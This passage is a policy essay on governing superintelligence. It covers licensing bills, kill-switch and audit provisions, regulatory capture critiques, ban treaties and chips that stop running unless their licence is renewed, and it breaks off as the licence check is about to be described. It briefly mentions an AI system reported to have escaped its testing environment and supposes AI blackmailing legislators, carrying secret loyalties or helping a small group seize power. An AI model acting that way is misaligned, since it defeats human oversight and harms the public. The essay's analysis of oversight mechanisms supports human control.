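Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a project that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reaches superintelligence so quickly that it becomes a world government in practice. AGI here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people. Forethought argues that, if this is a serious possibility, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run the project than a company or a single state, because if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Moving from one ruler to an electorate of 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million,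 while including all eight billion people multiplies that number by only another 80. Forethought holds these views weakly and doesn't claim that such a project would be best overall.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that a near-ideal future would be most likely with about 10,000 to 1 million powerholders, if they differed from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. The estimate leaves out considerations such as fairness, which would probably favour spreading power more widely. Even 10,000 is far more than the few controllers Herd has in mind.

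Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a design based on Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Choosing the AI's fundamental aims, releasing its weights or deploying it would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore veto those decisions but not make them alone.

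Half the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for them. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This would give the other governments a way to end American use of the system, at least until someone made an unencrypted copy. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

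Under one ruler, the outcome depends on that person's character. The project's rules are meant to work even if some members are bad, because the others can block them. The rules also deliberately keep every member a little insecure, whereas Herd relies on security to make his ruler kind.

Forethought acknowledges that the design would exclude most of the world's population from real power and might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. It also acknowledges that excluded countries might steal the weights or attack data centres, so the plan offers them a share of the equity, cheap access and promises to respect their sovereignty.

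*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes opening AI companies to investors worldwide within a framework set by government. It argues that this would be more practical than an Intelsat-style project, especially if AGI arrives soon. But owning shares doesn't necessarily bring control. Amazon and Google, for example, hold stakes in Anthropic without controlling it.

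## The case for licensing the developers of superintelligence

Licensing would let companies keep building advanced AI only while a public authority allowed it. Supporters think fines and lawsuits would come too late for a technology that could do irreversible harm. A licence lets officials examine a developer before anything goes wrong, and they can revoke it if the developer breaks its promises.

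### From a licensing agency to a testing bill

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should have an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke those licences. Six days later, Altman and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, test whether they met safety standards and restrict how widely they could deploy their systems. It opposed licences and audits for models below the threshold.

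The senators who had led the hearing, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that September under which an independent body would license and audit companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Their 2025 bill was more gradual. The Department of Energy would test the most advanced systems and use the results to help design licensing procedures, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would also draw up options for government control, including nationalisation, in case the tests suggested that superintelligence was likely. Legisletter's *S. 2938* adds that the department's reports would cover ideas for monitoring hardware and cloud computing.

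### Who would need a licence

Training compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model, is the easiest licensing trigger to write into law. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, would require developers to get a training licence for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Data centres would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, and firms that built products on a licensed model would need an application licence. These licences are for systems weaker than superintelligence, which ControlAI would ban outright.

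Licensing the hardware as well as the model gives the regulator another way to learn about a training run, because data centres would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. A data centre at ControlAI's limit would need a little over three years to train a model at the training limit. But a developer could still try to split the work among ten unlicensed sites just below the limit, which together could train the model in about four months.

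*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that training compute is a poor and worsening guide to danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly took less compute than the 10²⁶ operations that a California bill had used as its threshold. Training compute is also hard to define. For example, a law would have to say whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data. Companies could exploit the definition to keep their models just under the threshold.

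Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law that referred directly to dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. There is also no agreed way to measure many of these capabilities, and they are hardest to assess during training, when they are likely to emerge.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. Large companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators can follow their spending more easily than their training methods. American law already regulates many banks and insurers at the company level, while drug regulators start from the individual product. The proposal doesn't specify what the companies would have to do, so it could support anything from a duty to disclose to a full licence.

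A spending test would miss a group that stole a model's weights or waited until powerful AI became cheap. Hardware licences might catch both. A law could also combine tests. The main bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does this. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties for companies with higher revenue and AI spending. The heaviest duties are for those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

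Under the bill, officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. That works if ordinary models keep getting bigger, but if better algorithms let somebody build superintelligence with 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

### Conditions and inspection

A licence is useful only if its conditions are good and someone can check that they are met. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would register with the Department of Commerce, which would license auditors but not the developers themselves (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). But the Act's rules on inspection and suspension are detailed enough to show how a developer's licence might work.

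A large developer would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, covering its internal use of models as well as their release. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed auditor and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The auditor would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were good enough for each model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The developer would have 14 days to answer the auditor's recommendations, and the auditor would have another seven days to judge the answer. An auditor that failed to notice serious problems would lose its licence.

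In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and control over the pace of frontier AI development. The evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks.

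In June, Amodei had already asked for mandatory tests for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under the November outline, companies would assess each frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it. A government agency could block a release or a training run if a model crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh calls this something close to a licence to train, since the agency wouldn't have to show that disaster was imminent.

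The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) notes the gap between the two figures. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Part of the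 reasoning is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The measure is simple and doesn't depend on how much computing a company used. But it could miss the kind of improvement that made o1-mini so good, which came from training the model to reason and giving it time to do so.

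OpenAI has produced firmer rules elsewhere, but they have similar gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a framework the company published in June was far more specific about overriding state laws than about thresholds, measurement methods or who would do the assessments.

### Who could stop what

OpenAI's 2023 plan called for an international authority to enforce it, but Parekh observes that the company's November 2026 proposal names no enforcer. The other plans would give somebody the power to stop a model, though on very different grounds. One of them, the U.S. House of Representatives bill titled the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large providers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems.

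| Proposal | Who could order a stop | What they could stop | Grounds | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A board within the new regulator | Models and applications | The board considers them dangerous | None specified |
| Amodei | A government agency | Release or training | Capability beyond a threshold without matching safeguards | A defined administrative process |
| OpenAI | Nobody named | Development beyond a shared limit | Safeguards not yet proven | None specified |
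| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Development, deployment or internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing, then a federal district court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Anything from one account to the whole system | An incident such as loss of control | A petition to the Secretary, then a federal appeals court |

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act quickly and justify the decision afterwards. A provisional order requires only a preliminary judgement that the risk is imminent, and lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making new findings. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. Except on constitutional questions, courts can't intervene until the order is final, and even then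 it stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

The bill sets a much higher threshold for ordering a developer to stop a model than for requiring it to report an incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that developers would have to report some incidents, such as a thief gaining access to the weights or a company losing control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. To stop the model, the Secretary would need to find a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

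The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an order only after an incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. If the Secretary didn't answer, the request would be denied. The company could challenge the order in the appeals court within 60 days of the order. Unlike orders under the FRONTIER Act, these orders would have no expiry date.

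Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Democratic support, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the other bill the same day, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

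The House leadership showed little interest in legislating. In September, Speaker Mike Johnson said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Democrats will control both houses from January, but any law would still have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Amodei's ideas met a chilly reception outside Anthropic (Terry 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*), and some opponents suspect large developers of wanting rules that would keep competitors out.

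### What happens to the weights

A developer that loses its licence still has the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require it to preserve the weights, which investigators would need to find out what had gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would still apply if the company modified the model, passed it to a successor firm or used its outputs to train a new one. This would prevent some obvious evasions, but the orders wouldn't remove the weights from the developer's possession.

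Deleting a superintelligence's weights would be more final than suspending it, but would also destroy evidence, and a court that later found the regulator had made a mistake couldn't restore what the company had lost. Giving the weights to the government would preserve them but put a new group in control of the system. An independent custodian could hold them during an appeal, but somebody would have to check that the developer hadn't kept a copy. A licensing law would need to settle in advance what happens to the weights, because a regulator that suspended a superintelligence would have little time to look for a custodian.

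### A worked example

None of these proposals has a timetable for revoking a developer's licence. But suppose that Congress added a licence to the FRONTIER Act, made a serious breach of the licence's conditions grounds for an order, and kept the bill's deadlines. Suppose also that one condition requires a developer to record every instruction staff give its most capable model, and that an executive secretly turns off the recording for one team.

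| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The executive turns off the recording |
| 183 | The auditor discovers the gap in its six-monthly assessment |
| 186 | The auditor refers the case to the Secretary, who suspends the licence the same day |
| 196 | The company asks for a hearing on the last day allowed |
| 226 | The Secretary holds the hearing and rejects the company's case |
| 231 | The suspension would expire, so the Secretary has to revoke the licence by now |

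This is a slow case, because the auditor finds nothing until its next scheduled report and the company uses all the time it has. If the auditor had discovered the breach immediately, the Secretary could have suspended the licence by day 3 and revoked it by day 48. If the company hadn't asked for a hearing, the Secretary could have revoked the licence about ten days after suspending it. The company could sue in either case. The court would have ten days to set a schedule, but the bill sets no deadline for a judgment.

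The example also assumes that the Secretary acts at once. The bill sets no deadline for that decision, and the Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to correct the problem. The executive could correct it by turning the recording back on, but that would not recover the missing instructions. A sensible law would treat a breach like this one differently from a late report.

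Most of the 231 days pass before anybody outside the company knows about the breach, so faster detection would help much more than faster appeals. Amodei's embedded evaluators might notice the breach within days. Six months would be a very long time for a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself, long enough for two or three of Amodei's proposed waiting periods.

The company would be breaking the law if it kept using the model after day 186. The bill's penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day, so one violation that lasted a year could bring a fine of at most about $3.65 billion. That is slightly more than the average yearly AI spending of a company that just meets the threshold for the bill's strictest rules, which is $10 billion over three years. People who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which might deter executives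 more than the fine.

### What licensing would do about power

These proposals mainly address accidents and misuse by outsiders. When the Office of Rep. Obernolte announced the FRONTIER Act, Congresswoman Erin Houchin supported it by citing an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. An obedient superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a different problem.

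The AI Kill Switch Act would do little to stop a small group from using superintelligence to seize power. Most of the incidents that allow a shutdown involve an AI acting against the intentions of its developer or operator, and a system that helped its owners seize power at their request wouldn't cause an incident of that kind. The bill also covers only companies that offer their technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A group that kept a superintelligence to itself would be exempt unless the government used its power to change the definition by regulation.

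The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but its definition of catastrophic risk requires a minimum level of harm and also requires that the AI help with a weapon, escape control, or commit a serious crime such as extortion without meaningful human oversight. If a chief executive had an AI blackmail legislators and supervised it carefully, that would probably fall outside the definition. Other laws forbid blackmail, but they wouldn't give the Secretary the power to shut off the model.

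A licence could include conditions that apply to the controllers. A licensed company might have to tell the regulator whose instructions its most capable systems obey, and whose take priority if they conflict. It would also list everyone who could use a version without the normal safety restrictions. An auditor could compare that list with the record of instructions and test the model for secret loyalties. Some instructions could require approval from two people who don't report to each other. The regulator could also have to approve any change in who controls the company, as American regulators do for banks.

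Regulating companies instead of models would help most here. One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples is a developer that secretly abolishes an important internal check on its own behaviour. Rules about the model would not cover this, because the model would not change. A regulator responsible for the whole company could make keeping the check a condition of the licence. The FRONTIER Act requires risk plans to cover internal governance, but only to make sure that the company carries out the plan.

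Two of the November proposals could limit controllers, largely as a side effect. Amodei's waiting period would give auditors time to examine a new model before it helped to build its successor, the stage at which Davidson and colleagues fear an executive could insert a secret loyalty. The capability limits that Altman and Brockman propose would reduce how far any controller could outmatch everyone else. Both measures depend on controllers complying even when unobserved, and OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet have anyone to check compliance.

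A licence also gives power to whoever can withdraw it. The FRONTIER Act leaves the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who serves the president, and more than half of the risk in nonplus's estimate involves a head of government. ControlAI proposes a commission with staggered terms and a limit on members from any one party, which would be harder for a president to capture quickly.

The rules on hearings and evidence would protect companies from arbitrary decisions too. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticised the Commerce Department's use of export controls against an Anthropic model in 2026 because the department relied on powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official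 could still avoid the procedure by citing another reason.

Requiring companies to hold licenses would do little to restrain a government that used superintelligence itself. The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. In June, Amodei suggested limits on autonomous weapons at home and safeguards on how governments use AI, according to Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* goes further, proposing that Congress approve important government AI systems, much as the Senate approves senior officials. That would partly make up for losing soldiers and civil servants who might have resisted a president.

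## Two cases against licensing, one for wider access and one for no superintelligence

Under a licensing system, a few companies would build the most powerful AI and a regulator would try to supervise them. Some critics want many more people to work on frontier AI and expect licences to shut them out. Others want nobody to build superintelligence, because they doubt that any regulator could restrain a company that already had it.

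### How a licence could protect its holders

Objections to licensing came soon after Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. In June, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. In July, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing and surveillance would probably backfire by concentrating power.

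A common fear is regulatory capture, in which companies steer their regulator to their own advantage. Part of the reason is that a fixed cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If a licence costs every holder $50 million a year in audits, security and legal work, that is 0.5% of a $10 billion AI budget but half of a $100 million one. A large company might gladly pay if it keeps out a smaller rival.

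Large companies also know the most about testing and securing frontier models, so legislators ask them for advice. They can honestly recommend the precautions they already take, which would cost them nothing extra. Once the rules are in force, the regulator needs these companies' expertise, recruits from their staff and relies on them for access to the models.

Independent auditors might reduce that dependence, but Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, doubts that they would be independent. He estimates that an engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area works with about 600 people over a decade. If each of them had 600 different colleagues, the engineer could reach 360,000 people through two introductions, roughly the region's whole engineering workforce. Duncan admits that this ignores overlap. Knowing somebody at a company doesn't make an auditor lenient, but it would be hard to staff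 an audit with people who had no ties to the industry.

Capture could make a licence hard to revoke as well as hard to get. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes the US government and the leading AI companies as increasingly dependent on each other. The government needs the companies for its strategic lead and the stock market, and the companies accept much government control to stay in the race. Such a company would know that officials would hurt their own government by shutting it down.

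Some politicians think Anthropic wants regulatory capture. Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That October, White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the accusation "perplexing", according to The Decoder. In March 2026, Sacks objected to a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell AI chips. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that he also thought Anthropic's reasons might be ideological. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that he has called Amodei's November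 plan regulatory capture too.

Amodei had answered the general charge in August. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, and that the effect of regulation depends on what is in it. He is right that the contents matter more than the motives. Even a sincere company could propose rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and rules proposed out of self-interest could also protect the public. Sacks is an AI investor, so judging people by their motives would count against him too.

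### The research commons and the fear of state control

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, worries more about needing permission from companies than from a regulator. His July 2026 paper, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently degrade a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make. A licence would not address this unless its conditions covered how holders treat their customers, and it would give companies making such decisions an official status that their challengers lacked.

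Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing and state-of-the-art models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. His precedent is the internet, which engineers built on open protocols that anyone could use without permission. But a protocol costs almost nothing to copy, while he puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He accepts that the commons would have less money than the largest private developers, and hopes this would push its researchers towards methods those companies had overlooked.

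Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, draws a similar comparison with the personal computer in *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory. Hobbyists in the 1970s wanted small, cheap machines to replace the mainframes of companies such as IBM, and they largely got them. Barak concedes that AI is moving the other way, into ever larger data centres, but he still thinks that no company, government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence. He credits the success of the United States to its checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents. He would accept some danger to keep power divided, and cites the McCarthy period, when there were many Soviet spies but Americans later decided that the loss of freedom had not been worth it.

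Neither essay discusses licences by name or says what to do with a downloadable model that could help someone make a catastrophic weapon. A commons whose models were much weaker than the leading companies' could study AI and train independent experts, but it couldn't do much to resist the controllers of a superintelligence. Giving the commons its own superintelligence would bring back the dangers of wide distribution that led Herd to prefer a few controllers.

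Leicht expects the government to take control of frontier AI in any case, gradually and in response to alarming incidents. Under a 2026 executive order, the National Security Agency would decide which models raise security concerns, and the government would have four weeks to examine them before release. Leicht points out that officials could delay a model by testing slowly, without having to ban it. He expects new restrictions to start harsh, soften after protests and then stay in force. Downloadable models would be restricted first, because users can remove their safeguards and because the leading ones are Chinese.

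States failed to contain the printing press partly because having a press didn't help them find other presses. A government with the best AI could use it to watch other developers and monitor chips, so Leicht thinks control over AI could be self-sustaining.

He nevertheless wants Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act soon. Without a law, officials improvise, and a law passed in a panic tends to give the executive more power, as the PATRIOT Act did. He would also build up outside evaluators until they were better at testing models than the security agencies, so that the agencies could no longer claim that only they were qualified. If he is right, rejecting every licensing law would leave the president with more control over AI.

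### Exemptions, antitrust law and public computing

Legislators can spare small developers by setting high thresholds. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties, for example, would apply only to companies that spend far more on AI than any university laboratory does. Compliance is also a small expense for the largest companies, since an extra $50 million adds only 2.5% to a $2 billion training bill. The cost would weigh most on a challenger that had just grown large enough to be covered but was still much smaller than the leaders.

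Sacks doubts that a light system would stay light. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports his warning about an AI version of FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. He expects its standards to start as voluntary, become mandatory and put downloadable models at a disadvantage. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern because officials couldn't lower its thresholds, though Congress might.

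Antitrust law could block mergers between licence holders or stop a cloud company from refusing to rent computers to a rival, but it is much weaker against capture of the licensing agency. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, American companies are generally immune from antitrust liability for lobbying the government, even for rules that will hurt their competitors. Competition authorities could advise the agency against such rules, but usually couldn't sue the companies for requesting them.

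Public computing would help with the cost of entry, which is a bigger obstacle than a licence. Even some people who want to ban superintelligence support it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) suggests AI developed by governments under democratic oversight or by nonprofits, and public funds that hold shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens. Whoever allocated the public computers would decide who could do frontier research, so public computing would need its own protection against favouritism.

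Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a researcher who has a copy can keep using it without staying on good terms with anyone, which is not true of a licence or a public computer. For the same reason, a licensing authority that discovered a danger after release would have no remedy, so it would have to act beforehand. An American licence also wouldn't bind a foreign developer. In July 2026, Sacks used the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that beat leading American systems on several benchmarks, to argue against regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

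Aguirre doubts that open models would do much to spread power. Free operating systems have existed for decades, but Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the market. Open models would also leave differences in hardware. If two groups download the same superintelligence and one has a thousand times as many chips, it can run about a thousand times as many copies. Publishing the weights would take power away from whoever had kept them secret, but much of it would go to the owners of data centres.

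### Why some people would license nobody

Aguirre accepts licences for weaker AI, with stricter conditions for more capable systems, but not for superintelligence. His main reason is that nobody could control it. He compares a person trying to do so to a fern trying to control General Motors. If we assume that AI obeys, that reason no longer applies, but the people who control the AI are still a danger. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, told Clearer Thinking that concentrated power is a concern even apart from extinction.

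*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on competition between the United States and China, makes the argument about controllers most directly. It starts from two beliefs held by supporters of a race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that rival governments understand this. It then argues that anyone who holds these beliefs should oppose a race. A system strong enough to defeat another superpower's armed forces would also be strong enough to defeat the rest of its own country. The company, project leader or security officials in charge of the system could stage a coup, and democracy would survive only if they chose to preserve it.

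A serious problem for licensing is that a regulator relies on courts, police and ultimately soldiers to enforce its orders. If a licensed company could use its system to overpower all of them, the regulator could not enforce a decision to revoke the licence. The regulator would have to act before the system became that powerful, when the company could still argue that nothing had gone wrong.

The conclusion depends on someone gaining a sudden lead. Katzke and Futerman say that if AI improved gradually, other states could probably keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. A government could also keep up with its own companies. They accept that a superintelligence might put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as we would want a soldier to. But they think a secret and hurried project would be unlikely to produce one that did.

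Their case for stopping uses game theory. In their illustrative scores, two states that both refrain from building superintelligence get 10 each, and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a trust dilemma because, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a state that expects its rival to refrain does best by refraining too.

With these scores, cooperation also requires little trust. If the rival will refrain with probability *p*, refraining is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so refraining is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Inspectors could therefore miss a good deal of cheating and still make cooperation worthwhile. But if winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would have to think its rival more likely than not to refrain, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better.

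Katzke and Futerman give winning the race a low score partly because the winner could lose its democracy. A president who expected to control the system personally might not see that as a loss, and an autocrat has no democracy to lose. The argument works well for a country weighing its own interests, but much less well for the heads of government who account for more than half the risk in nonplus's estimate.

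### Where a ban would draw the line

Aguirre would ban training any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, or running one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Below those caps, developers would face the strictest legal liability for systems that combined high intelligence, broad ability and autonomy. Systems that lacked one of the three could qualify for milder rules. He thinks such tools would provide most of what people want from AI, though cures for some diseases would take longer.

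Aguirre's cap on speed applies to each AI system, not to each company. The coup report estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough computing power to run a thousand systems at that limit. His caps would restrict how intelligent each system could become, but one company could still have a very large AI workforce.

MIRI's far stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and less than developers had used for some models already on the market. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² would need no permission.

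To enforce this, countries would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips above a set limit into declared facilities. The limit is the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach the banned level, so a secret project would need either a much larger cluster or years of computing. Inspectors would monitor the declared chips, and governments would look for others using satellites, power consumption, supply records and whistleblowers. An essay in Persuasion says this might work because the largest AI data centres use as much power as small cities and are easy to see from space. It also warns that better algorithms and chips could make superintelligence too small to monitor within a few years.

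The agreement would also ban some research, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed each year is a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, the thousandfold difference between their limit and Aguirre's equals a little over six years of progress. They would have governments interview AI researchers and track where they work, starting with perhaps 5,000 people at the leading companies.

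The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, it wasn't clear that existing models could do much AI research themselves. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading developers, so a new agreement would also have to include checks on what people were using existing models for. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder than detecting a training run.

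A ban could protect incumbents too. Companies could keep selling models they trained before it began, including those above the limit, while nobody could legally train a new model above the limit to compete. Those companies would lose the chance to build superintelligence, but they might have a more secure monopoly on ordinary AI than any licence would give them.

### Who would control the enforcers

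A body that could inspect every data centre and stop any training run would be powerful in its own right. Katzke and Futerman largely avoid this problem by expecting little enforcement. They argue that if every state knows a race could start a war, fear of war may be enough to prevent the race. But a single reckless ruler could ignore that risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), also disagree with Katzke and Futerman. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, argues that some governments might not understand the danger and would go ahead, so a treaty would need real monitoring and enforcement.

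Aguirre admits that within one country his caps would look a lot like nationalising computation, but replies that this is safer than merging the government with the AI companies and nationalising the AI itself. Enforcement would go through the few companies that make and sell advanced chips, using hardware that needs permission to keep running. Each permission could require approval from several authorities. Officials wouldn't need to see anyone's data or models, which would limit what they could learn about citizens. But the authorities would also have to be willing to refuse permission to their own government.

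Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries, but they mainly compare this risk with that of having no agreement, in which case they expect a private company to build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people to control it. Since nobody would have superintelligence under the agreement, its officials would still depend on human staff who could refuse orders or report abuses, and would find it hard to entrench themselves.

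The United States and China would hold most of the power. They would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, which could add others. Each could veto the technical staff's decisions. The council could order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence services and, as a last resort, on sabotage or military strikes, which the draft allows against anyone trying to build superintelligence.

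This arrangement depends on the two governments distrusting each other. They could also amend the agreement whenever both consented, while other countries could only make recommendations. If the American and Chinese leaders decided to build a superintelligence together, no other country would have a vote on it.

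## The case for access that ends unless permission is renewed

To stop a developer, somebody usually has to act against its will. A regulator has to issue an order and get it enforced, and under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, one government might have to sabotage another's data centre. Some researchers would instead build AI chips that stop working unless their owner keeps obtaining new permission. Anyone with the power to grant permission could then end a system's use by doing nothing, so the system's controllers would have to persuade them to renew it.

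There is also a technical reason to make access end unless permission is renewed. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place that may be shielded or offline. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) add in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a command to stop. If the chip instead needs renewed permission to keep running, blocking that permission would only make it stop sooner.

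The political decision could also be made earlier. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has his own version of the idea. According to Coinlive, he told a critic that enforcement through hardware lets people make the critical decisions before the dangerous period begins. Governments could require the chips while no company was strong enough to resist, and the restriction would already be in place when one became strong enough.

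### How a chip would check its licence

A hardware licence is a short digital message. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes one that contains the chip's identity number, a licence number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The paper's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

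The regulator signs the message with a private key, which it keeps secret. The chip holds the matching public key, which can confirm that a signature is genuine but can't produce one. Someone who extracted the public key from a chip still couldn't forge a licence. The process then runs as follows:

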